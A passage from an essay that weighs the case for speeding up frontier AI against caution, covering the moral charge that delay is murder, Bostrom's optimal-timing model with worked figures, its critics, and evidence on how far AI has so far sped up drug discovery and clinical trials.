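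The FDA's critics also argue that regulators should worry more about needless delay than about bad drugs. When a bad drug makes people ill, doctors notice and the company withdraws it. Nobody notices when a good drug is missing. The same is true of many AI products, whose faults show up early and hurt few people. But if an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to withdraw it or to question the officials who had allowed it. A regulator worried about his career may therefore be too strict about small AI accidents and not strict enough about the risk of extinction.

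### Does the murder charge prove too much?

If it is murder to leave a life-saving technology uncreated, as Andreessen's argument implies, then an investor who backs a video game instead of a malaria vaccine is a murderer too, which hardly anyone believes. Rachels observes in *Killing and letting die* (Encyclopedia of Ethics, 2001) that we don't think of ourselves as murderers when we fail to give to famine relief, or even as accessories to murder when we fail to give blood or sign a donor card. By the same standard, the AI companies would be guilty of any death they could have prevented by spending their money on patients instead. The physician Emilia Javorsky said on a podcast by the Center for Humane Technology that more than $540 billion was going into AI and its infrastructure in 2026. The National Cancer Institute, the main public funder of American cancer research, gets $7.2 billion.

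Andreessen could answer that he condemns only people who block a rescue, not those who fail to pay for one. This is reasonable, but it brings back the distinction between doing and allowing harm, so companies that slow down voluntarily would be innocent. Many ordinary laws also block rescues. A tax on profits leaves a drug company less money for research, and a limit on immigration may keep out a chemist who would have discovered a drug. These laws may be mistaken, but few people would call them murder.

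A bolder answer is to accept that most of us are doing something seriously wrong. Peter Singer argued along these lines in his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". If you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, you ought to wade in, even though you will get your clothes muddy. Singer's principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He thought distance made no difference, so it is wrong to buy clothes just to look well dressed when the money could go to famine relief. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels went further and argued that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. An accelerationist could likewise argue that it is wrong to neglect medical research that would save lives, and that slowing AI is wrong for the same reason.

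This reply is consistent, but it makes the charge less useful against AI caution. If almost everyone in a rich country is guilty, the advocates of caution are no worse than their neighbors. Anyone who takes Singer seriously should also begin with medicines that already exist, since they could save people this year. And Singer requires us to help only when we would not sacrifice anything of comparable importance. Advocates of caution believe that rushing AI would put everyone's life at risk, including the patients', and if they are right, Singer's principle supports them.

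### When caution is callous

Two officials might each turn back a truck that has a 5 percent chance of carrying the infection. One then calls every hospital in the region to find a clean batch and visits the patients herself, while the other goes to lunch. They made the same decision, and the arithmetic supports it, but only the second official is callous. The first cared about the patients' deaths but found that the danger to the town outweighed them, while the second gave the deaths no weight and would have turned the truck back just as readily for a 0.1 percent chance.

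People can also avoid feeling a loss by denying that it exists. Meyer asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine. Hardly anyone was, but many hopes for new cures rest on the same general models that advocates of caution want to slow. Someone who told patients that they would lose nothing from a slowdown would be misleading them, and perhaps himself. Accelerationists face the same temptation, because if they dismiss the danger of AI, they don't have to accept that haste could kill people.

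Some prominent critics of the AI race have lost parents to cancer. Javorsky's father died more than a decade ago, and Tristan Harris's mother died in 2018. Harris, who interviewed Javorsky for the podcast, says that anyone with a sick relative wants to speed up whatever might save them. Both oppose the race partly because they doubt superintelligence would cure cancer, so they don't believe they are giving up a cure.

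Dario Amodei does believe it, so the charge is harder to make against him. His father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors then cured about half the time. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that three or four years later they cured about 95 percent of cases. About nine in ten of the patients who died at the old rate would have lived at the new one. Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that he says doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

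In July 2025, Amodei said on a podcast that he got very angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. In September 2026 he called for slowing down, but he still described AI's benefits as incredible and said he felt the urgency personally. Unless he is pretending, he has weighed the harm of delay and decided that the danger is greater.

A cynic will point out that Amodei, as a chief executive, has reasons to tell a moving story about his father. Even if he is sincere, he may have wrongly weighed the dangers of AI against the lives it could save. If he is right about how soon AI could cure most major diseases, many other people could lose their fathers during a delay of a year or two. His mistake would be about how dangerous AI is or what researchers could do with the extra time, and his own losses don't make him an authority on either.

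## How much risk should people who are dying accept for a cure?

A patient with a fatal heart condition may sensibly agree to an operation that could kill her, because she will soon die without it. Everyone else is in a similar position, because aging will kill them too, only more slowly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) uses this fact to build a mathematical case for developing superintelligence quickly. He does so even though he still thinks AI could destroy humanity, a view his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a great deal to spread.

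### Surgery or Russian roulette?

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age. This makes the AI race different from Russian roulette, to which critics often compare it, because someone who refuses to play roulette goes home healthy. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass she has some months left and a small risk of death that accumulates each day. The operation is far more dangerous than a day of waiting, but if it succeeds she gains years of better health. Whether and when she should have it depends on how much risk she can bear, how good her life would be afterwards, and whether a more skillful surgeon will soon be available.

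Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On the contrasting impersonal view, possible future people count too, so losing the whole future would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now living. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for another paper.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, people would live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying in a given year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

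That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence cured many diseases but left aging alone, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the highest risk worth taking would be 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if life also became twice as good. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because he doesn't account for accidents becoming rarer, or for more exotic possibilities such as copying minds into computers. But he also assumes that a successful launch rejuvenates everyone immediately, and how fast AI could deliver cures is a separate question.

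### A case worked by hand

Instead of going ahead now or giving up for good, a developer could wait while researchers make the system safer, although people would go on dying in the meantime.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent today and falls at a rate *k* of 10 percent a year. Each person's yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch.

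If everyone waits a year, the risk falls by about 5 percentage points. Each point is worth 14 years of life expectancy (1 percent of 1,400), so the average person gains about 70 years. But each person also has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during the year and missing the launch. At a 50 percent risk, the launch is worth 700 years on average, so the loss is about 17 years, and waiting is clearly better.

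As the risk falls, each further year removes fewer points, and missing the launch costs more. Waiting stops being worthwhile at the risk *p* where the gain equals the loss:

*k* × *p* + *m*₁ = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*)

The small term *m*₁ is the ordinary year of life that people enjoy while they wait. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

which here is 0.0243 / 0.125, or about 19.4 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent and shrinks at this rate reaches 19.4 percent after ln(0.50 / 0.194) / 0.10 years, or about nine and a half. Launching then gives people some 900 more years on average, against 700 for launching today and 40 for never launching.

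Bostrom reaches the same rule in his Appendix A by writing down life expectancy as a function of the launch date and finding its maximum. His answer for this case is 9.4 years, because by 10 percent a year he means that each year's risk is nine tenths of the last, which makes *k* slightly higher than 0.10. These are some of his other results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
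|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years where this table gives 31.4. A commenter on the LessWrong forum found the paper's error by rerunning the model.

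If safety never improves, the assumptions favor launching at once even with a 95 percent risk, because a 5 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, more than the 40 years people would otherwise have. The best wait is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, people die during the wait with almost no gain in safety.

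Whether this model supports the accelerationist's case against AI caution depends on the assumed risk and the rate of progress on safety. If the risk is 50 percent and safety improves steadily, the best wait is longer than any delay that supporters of pacing have asked for. If the risk is 5 percent, the median answer in Grace's 2023 survey, the best choice is to launch as soon as possible, unless safety is improving very quickly.

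The model also exaggerates the danger of waiting. Its death rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, while most real deaths come late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 1 percent of the world's population a year, not 2.5 percent. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it should stay near 1 percent for the next two decades. With a rate of 1 percent in the formula, it's best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 8 percent, which takes almost 18 years in the worked case. Bostrom keeps the higher rate in most of his later models, so they are also biased towards an earlier launch.

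### Impatience, better lives and fear of losing everything

Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate of 3 percent, at which a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. In his simplest model, this makes 1,400 more years worth less than twice as much as the usual 40, and the highest risk worth taking in a choice between now and never falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. In the worked case, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3.

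By contrast, the prospect of a better life after the launch shortens the wait. If that life is twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years, even with the discounting. But if risk falls by 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at once while the risk is above 34 percent, because the better the future is, the more it matters to reach it alive.

Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this reluctance with a curve from health economics, on which each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before. Using it lengthens the wait before launch from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch is still about 21 percent. He concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't change the overall picture, but his curve doesn't assume much risk aversion. Someone whose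 preferences followed it would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40 percent chance of dying today to double the years they had left. Many people would probably call that reckless, and a curve that assumed more risk aversion would mean longer waits.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk*. In his basic example, AI makes people 10 percent richer every year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity, and society decides how long to run it before stopping for good. A year of life is initially worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10 percent of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth about 6 percent, so society should continue. But as people grow richer, their lives become worth more to them relative to extra goods.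 Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, society should run AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become about 55 times richer. If it is worth only a quarter as much, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and have run a risk of about 4 percent. Economists regard both assumptions as reasonable, so no one can use Jones's model to determine how much risk to take for the sake of wealth.

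Bostrom's summary of Jones's work notes that society should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as speeding up growth. A second car adds less to most lives than the first did, but a healthy fiftieth year may be as good as the forty-ninth. The strongest case for taking large risks with AI therefore rests on medicine. An accelerationist who promises mainly growth should accept much smaller risks, at least on behalf of people who are already comfortable.

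### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to advance quickly once the dangerous system exists, but soon slow down. Until it exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it does, they can probe it directly and use it to help with their research. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months, 25 percent a year for the next twelve months, and 10 percent a year or less after that.

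A pause is therefore most useful just after developers have built the system and before they release it widely. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is 50 percent now, and it falls by 5 percent a year until the system arrives. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years, exactly as long as the fast progress does. If people could also choose when the system arrives, they should follow the strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and build it immediately, then pause for the same 1.3 years.

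The slogan makes the strategy sound safer than it is. At the scenario's own rates, the risk after the 1.3-year pause is still about 20 percent if the system took five years to arrive, and about 26 percent if developers hurried. Bostrom also assumes that racing to build the system won't make it harder to pause afterward. But he says that the pause with the fewest side effects is one in which the leading company uses up its lead over its rivals, and that current leads are a few months. Companies that have raced each other for years may not have 1.3 years to spare, unless they or their governments have already agreed to slow down together. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted to make roughly that kind of agreement possible.

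In another version, developers test the system repeatedly, launching soon if it keeps passing and waiting if it fails. The tests can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but they still help. In one scenario, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and reduce the average risk at launch from 15 percent to 11.5 percent. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

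Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. Work could move to secret programs or less scrupulous countries. An exemption for national security could shift AI development from civilians to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast when it ended. And a short pause might become permanent, particularly if the people in charge are always healthy, middle-aged and able to wait a little longer. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully. But racing can fail in as many ways, and he doesn't list those, so his list isn't a comparison of the two.

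People would have much less reason to accept risk from AI if doctors learned to slow aging without superintelligence. If we became confident that the death toll from aging would fall by 90 percent within five years, most people alive now could expect to be alive in 50 years, and they could spend those years making AI safe. About as many people would die during that wait as die in less than ten years today. One LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, though he models safety research in great detail. Bostrom agreed in reply that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline. People who want AI slowed down could therefore support such medicine, because anything that lowers the death rate means fewer people die during a delay.

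### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date varies from person to person. As a rough guide, a person who cared only about the length of her own life could put her own death rate into the formula, keeping the 10 percent yearly fall in risk. A patient with a death rate of 50 percent a year should want the launch as soon as the risk is below about 83 percent. Someone of 80 with a death rate of 5 percent should wait until it is below about 33 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so he gains no safety from launching this year and should wait for as long as he stays healthy and the risk keeps falling.

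It can be reasonable for dying people to accept enormous risks for a cure. If the treatment endangered nobody else, it would be hard to justify keeping it from them. But a launch happens on the same date for everybody, so a patient who is right to accept an 83 percent risk for herself would also be imposing it on a 20-year-old who has good reason to refuse.

Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch. Many philosophers and economists hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of them can't wait for better odds. He argues that poor people have fewer years left on average than rich people because they die younger, even though poor countries have younger populations.

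Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that a person of 80 has already had a full life while a child has not. He concedes that anyone who holds it should favor much later dates, but argues that old age is unattractive mainly because of the illness and loneliness that come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they evidently still valued being alive.

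He is probably right that life doesn't lose its value at 70. But in his argument about priority, he considers only who is badly off before the launch. If the launch kills everyone, children end up with the least life. A planner who wanted above all to avoid the worst individual fates would have to give their deaths extra weight, which would favor waiting. He also assumes that the sick and the poor would receive the new treatments.

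Many people would set their own interests aside. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom agrees, but points out that the grandchildren may want an earlier one for her sake, and he guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out.

### What if future people count?

Bostrom's most famous argument on the subject favors patience. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he estimated that a civilization that settled our part of the universe could support more than 10²³ people, over ten trillion for every person now alive. Every year of delay wastes the energy of many stars, but galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of centuries would lose only a tiny part of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He added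 that those who care only about existing people should modify this conclusion, because people alive today also need progress to arrive in time for them.

Damon Binder built a simple model in 2021 that applies the impersonal view to the timing of superintelligence. It leads to almost the same rule as before. But an individual's death matters little to humanity's long future, so the danger in waiting is now that something else, such as an engineered plague, destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1 percent a year and the risk from AI falls at 10 percent a year, it's best to launch when the AI risk is down to 1 percent. If the AI risk starts at 50 percent, that takes 39 years instead of nine and a half. If the other dangers came to 1 percent a year, the threshold would be 9 percent and the wait 17 years.

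At present rates, more than two billion people would die during those 39 years. The charge of callousness is strongest here. Someone who takes the impersonal view may grieve for every one of them, but their deaths hardly affect the calculation. But people who want a delay of a year or two don't need this view. If they think the risk is high and the time would reduce it, they can justify the delay by the interests of people now alive.

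### Can anyone predict the far future?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, wants AI to go faster, and he rejects calculations about billions of years. He argues that nobody would start a ruinous war for great benefits in a billion years, and that people are right to ignore such reasoning. He adds that experts with plenty of data can't agree on what a housing policy will do in 20 years. He concludes that we should judge AI as we judge other policies, by the effects we can foresee, which include better medicine and greater wealth for billions of living people.

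Extinction seems to be an exception, because a species that has died out will predictably stay extinct. Barnett replies that an asteroid might leave a dead planet, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably carry on, build their own civilization and perhaps settle the galaxy. That would be a disaster for the eight billion people they killed, but it would not leave the universe empty. Those who want delay would also have to show that it would permanently change the far future and not just postpone the handover to machines.

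Whether this answers Bostrom's 2003 argument depends on what the machines would be like. If they had no experiences, or cared only about some pointless goal, a galaxy full of them might be worth no more than an empty one. Barnett thinks it is confused to assume that only biological brains can matter morally. He may be right, but the particular systems that killed us might still not have lives worth living. Nobody knows whether they would, and on the impersonal view even a small chance that they would not makes extinction matter enormously. His general doubt about long-range forecasts is more convincing against people who claim to know how a policy adopted today will shape events in a million years.

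A year's delay seems clearly worthwhile to Barnett if it reduces the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a decade's delay for a single point does not, because he estimates that nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At 170,000 deaths a day, the figure would be about 620 million, still far more than the roughly 80 million expected deaths that one percentage point of extinction risk represents.

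If we count only people now alive and count each death equally, a year's delay would lose at most about 62 million lives. To save as many, it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point. A three-month delay, about what Lifland expects from pacing, would have to reduce it by a fifth of a point. This calculation favors accelerationists because it assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it launched.

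Barnett wants speed mainly because he thinks delay would fail even this modest test. He believes the risk is very low and that pausing would hardly change it. He says cars, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them and fixed what went wrong, not because somebody stopped to think. That is true of technologies whose failures leave most people alive to learn from them. He therefore disagrees with supporters of pacing mostly about the facts, and he can make his case without accusing them of callousness.

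### The critics and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom's paper upset many people who had learned about the dangers of AI from him. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström ranks Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, but calls the accelerationism he sees in the paper "abhorrent". He is astonished that someone who made his name by defending the interests of future generations would leave those interests out. He grants that Bostrom openly acknowledges the omission, but he believes a thinker is responsible for which questions he answers now and which he postpones, particularly if the future in which he would answer them may never come.

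Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a LessWrong comment that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* neglects even the people whose interests it claims to count. He says that besides long and pleasant lives, they want their children to be happy, and they want the world to carry on and be one they can understand. Häggström adds that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, few would say 20 percent, or even 1 percent, and most would think the question was crazy. He considers it paternalistic to dismiss their answers on the grounds that they would choose differently if they thought about it properly, and very dangerous when the decision could kill everyone. He also thinks a decision of this size needs the consent of most of the world's population.

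The model leaves out the wish for humanity to continue, which is a serious gap because people alive now have that wish. Another commenter tested how much it matters by keeping Bostrom's assumptions, except that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to 11 years away. People could still expect to live another thousand years or so, and by the model's figures the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19. In every case he ran, the launch came at least four years later. Bostrom's results therefore hold only for people who care almost exclusively about those now living.

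Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks people obviously do care about humanity's future. He suggests that nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, though on a strict person-affecting view nobody would have been harmed. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on comforts for the present population than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and often leave future generations large debts. A third participant cited a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked plainly about human extinction did not find it uniquely bad. Both sides have a point, since people can care about humanity's future and still do little for it. But it wouldn't take much concern to give up a tenth of one's life expectancy if a thousand years would still be left.

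Habryka also compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of a man who will kill anybody to save his own life, and called it "deeply sociopathic". That is unfair, because many who hold the view are altruists who think it matters more to help existing people than to create new ones. His better objection applied Bostrom's reasoning to earlier generations. They were dying too, and if they had gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality, we would probably not be here.

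Several critics pointed out that some outcomes would be worse than death. A few powerful people might control a superintelligence and use it to dominate or torment everyone else forever. Bostrom's calculations are too optimistic if such a future is at all likely, because he treats death as the worst outcome.

Another critic noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. In the simplest version of the model, then, killing 96 percent of people for certain and letting the rest live for 1,400 years would be just as good as taking a 96 percent risk of killing everyone. Hardly anyone would agree to the certain killing, and the gamble is arguably worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to continue the species. Bostrom answered that he didn't mean the simple model to show that a 97 percent risk is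 acceptable, although his paper's table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He said the figure is only the highest risk at which a launch would still raise life expectancy, in a model that leaves out many important things. He also thought that killing people chosen by lot might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same. That reply relies on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, so accelerationists who call delay murder can't use it in their own defense.

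Bostrom's general reply is that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks ethics may be so complicated that we have to study one part at a time, and he would give this view some seats in a "moral parliament" alongside others. His earlier papers worked out the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments behave, and he asked Habryka whether those papers deserved the same condemnation. This is a good defense of writing the paper, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the results as advice, because the results don't take the other moral views into account.

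Kulveit predicted that people would use the paper as advice anyway, repeating the surgery analogy and the line about the harbor and retreating to the careful assumptions only when somebody objected. Bostrom admitted that this was plausible, and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message". Häggström had nightmares about the paper reaching policymakers, and worried that it would encourage Dario Amodei, who called for slowing down a few months later. The paper states that it supports no particular policy, but it also says unconditionally that surgery is the appropriate analogy. One version says it "becomes clear" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the LessWrong version calls this only "plausible".

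In a February 2026 post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the paper's abstract, which included the phrase "from a person-affecting stance." Few readers outside philosophy would know that this phrase excludes everyone not yet born.

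## How soon would faster frontier AI help the sick?

About 62 million people die each year, and a slowdown in AI harms them only if faster AI would have saved them. Bostrom's model assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence immediately makes everyone young and healthy. Real patients would have to wait for a treatment to be found, tested, approved and delivered, and AI speeds up some of these steps far more than others.

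### Amodei's forecast

In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei gave his reasons for forecasting cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. In that essay, the five to ten years begin only when "powerful AI" arrives. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can direct laboratory work through a computer, and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten.

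Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each, and the discoveries often come long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent holds biology back, and that far more talent would make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

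The results he considers likely include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, preventing Alzheimer's disease, and extending the human lifespan to 150 years. He admits that he used no rigorous method and that the details will almost certainly be wrong.

Amodei also lists five limits on what intelligence can do. Cells, animals and people react at their own speed, scientists often lack good data, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and habits restrict what people may do, and physics makes some things impossible. He expects these limits to constrain progress heavily at first, then less as AI finds ways around them, for example through cell models that reduce the need for animal experiments. Because of these limits, he forecasts a tenfold speedup and doubts that a century of progress could happen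 in one year.

Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need a huge trial to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. A drug that works very well needs less proof. Regulators authorized the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 after nine months, and Amodei assumes about a year for each of the drugs he imagines.

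The COVID vaccines are a favorable example. The virus was spreading so fast that enough unvaccinated volunteers fell ill within a few months to show that the vaccines worked. Nobody could test a drug for preventing Alzheimer's that quickly, however good it was, because people on the placebo would take years to develop the disease. CRISPR also looks more obvious in hindsight than it could have in 1990, when it was one of countless unexplained oddities in bacteria.

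### AI-designed drugs in trials

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best test so far of AI's ability to invent a medicine. The disease scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how the company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose a target protein and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The work took about 18 months, and a first trial in 78 healthy people found the drug safe enough for further testing.

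The next trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China and divided them among three doses and a placebo. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 less (Insilico Medicine, 2026). According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a change of about 80 milliliters is enough to matter to a patient. The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 people, and the trial was mainly meant to check safety. Insilico began a larger trial in July 2026, with 320 patients taking the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, so the full results can't arrive before the second half of 2027.

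Another drug, zasocitinib, is closer to pharmacies. The Japanese company Takeda is seeking approval for it as a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Its developers used AI, according to World Pharma Today. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), 35 percent of patients who took it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 14 percent of those who took Sotyktu, an existing pill. The FDA should decide on it by the middle of March 2027. Zasocitinib blocks the same protein as Sotyktu, so researchers already knew what to target. Psoriasis kills few people, so even a very successful drug would prevent few deaths.

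As of October 2026, the FDA had approved no drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). But IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed the first phase.

Drugs normally pass through three phases of trials. Phase I checks safety in a small group, Phase II tests for the first signs that the drug works, and Phase III confirms them in a large group. Santoro (2026), writing for ProMarket, reports a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. Between 80 and 90 percent passed Phase I, compared with about half of drugs normally, but their success rate in Phase II was the usual 40 percent or so. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*,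 found the same pattern in a more recent group of drugs from small companies, with 75 percent passing Phase I and an ordinary rate in Phase II. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but there is little sign yet that these molecules are more likely to treat disease effectively.

### What general-purpose models have added

None of this evidence is about models such as Claude or GPT-6. By early 2021, well before ChatGPT appeared, Insilico had chosen the molecule that became rentosertib. General-purpose models have only recently begun to contribute to laboratory biology. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient.

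In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 AI agents, working mostly on their own, had searched a huge DNA database and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. The company's experts don't know what the system does (Bassi 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*), and the announcement was controversial (Hunt 2026, *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). The announcement is still relevant to Amodei's argument, because he thinks AI could speed up the search for the next CRISPR. But CRISPR itself took 25 years to become a tool, and nobody knows whether the new system ever will.

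The most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), a report on work with six drug developers. The journalist Long Yue summarizes the results in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Divergence Labs, which works on food allergies, used Claude to produce about 35,000 antibody designs in a month with little human help. Early screening found three that beat the standard drug at stripping the allergy antibody IgE from immune cells. At Enveda, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents, found all 11 problems human reviewers had found and flagged seven they had missed. This cut the human work from more than 25 hours to less than three.

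Anthropic also bought Mithril Medicine, a company with a single employee who had used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. In under 18 months he took a treatment for a rare childhood muscular dystrophy from an idea to encouraging first results in mice. Human trials could start at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

On November 24, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general models can themselves design proteins, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. All these figures come from companies that sell the models, and a protein that binds to its target in a dish is still far from being a medicine. But two years ago, an optimist could have offered most of this only as a prediction.

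### From a target to a patient

The usual objection to Amodei is that AI speeds up the parts of medicine that were already quick. Drug development begins with choosing a target, usually a protein whose activity researchers hope to change. Many failures start here, because a drug can act on its target exactly as intended and still do nothing for the disease. Santoro argues that AI can learn chemistry because chemists know its rules and have vast amounts of data, but it can't learn the rules of a disease that nobody understands.

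Researchers then need a molecule that hits the target, and AI clearly helps them find one faster. Insilico says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate ready for safety tests, one to three years less than the industry's usual two and a half to four years. AI also saves money at this stage, but early research is not the main expense. Santoro estimates that bringing one drug to market costs about $2.6 billion, mostly for trials and for the drugs that fail in them.

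Trials take the longest. A paper from OpenAI on the slowdown in the life sciences gives a median of 8.3 years for the clinical development of an innovative drug, out of 12 to 15 years from first research to approval. Only 7.9 percent of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. Some of the development time depends on human bodies, since doctors who want to know whether patients breathe better after 52 weeks have to wait that long. But much of it goes on finding volunteers, signing contracts and preparing for the next phase. According to Roland, development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade because the gaps between trials had grown longer and so had the trials themselves, partly because of slow enrollment.

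AI can help with some of this, as the document checks at Enveda suggest, but the biologist Ruxandra Teslo doubts that it will be enough. Amodei had speculated in an interview that better-designed drugs would shorten trials to about a year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that the biggest barriers to progress are "rarely a lack of intelligence". Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* takes up her view that changing policy would probably do more than technology to make trials cheaper and faster.

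Regulatory review now takes less time than its critics often suppose. Since 1992 the FDA has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9, so even an instant decision would bring a drug to patients less than a year sooner.

An approved drug still has to reach the people who need it. Modern pills cure hepatitis C in about 95 percent of patients who take them, but two thirds of patients don't get proper treatment, according to the research notes to Demsas (2026), *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*. The cure already exists, and a more capable AI model wouldn't give these patients access to a doctor or the money for treatment.

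### The optimists' reply

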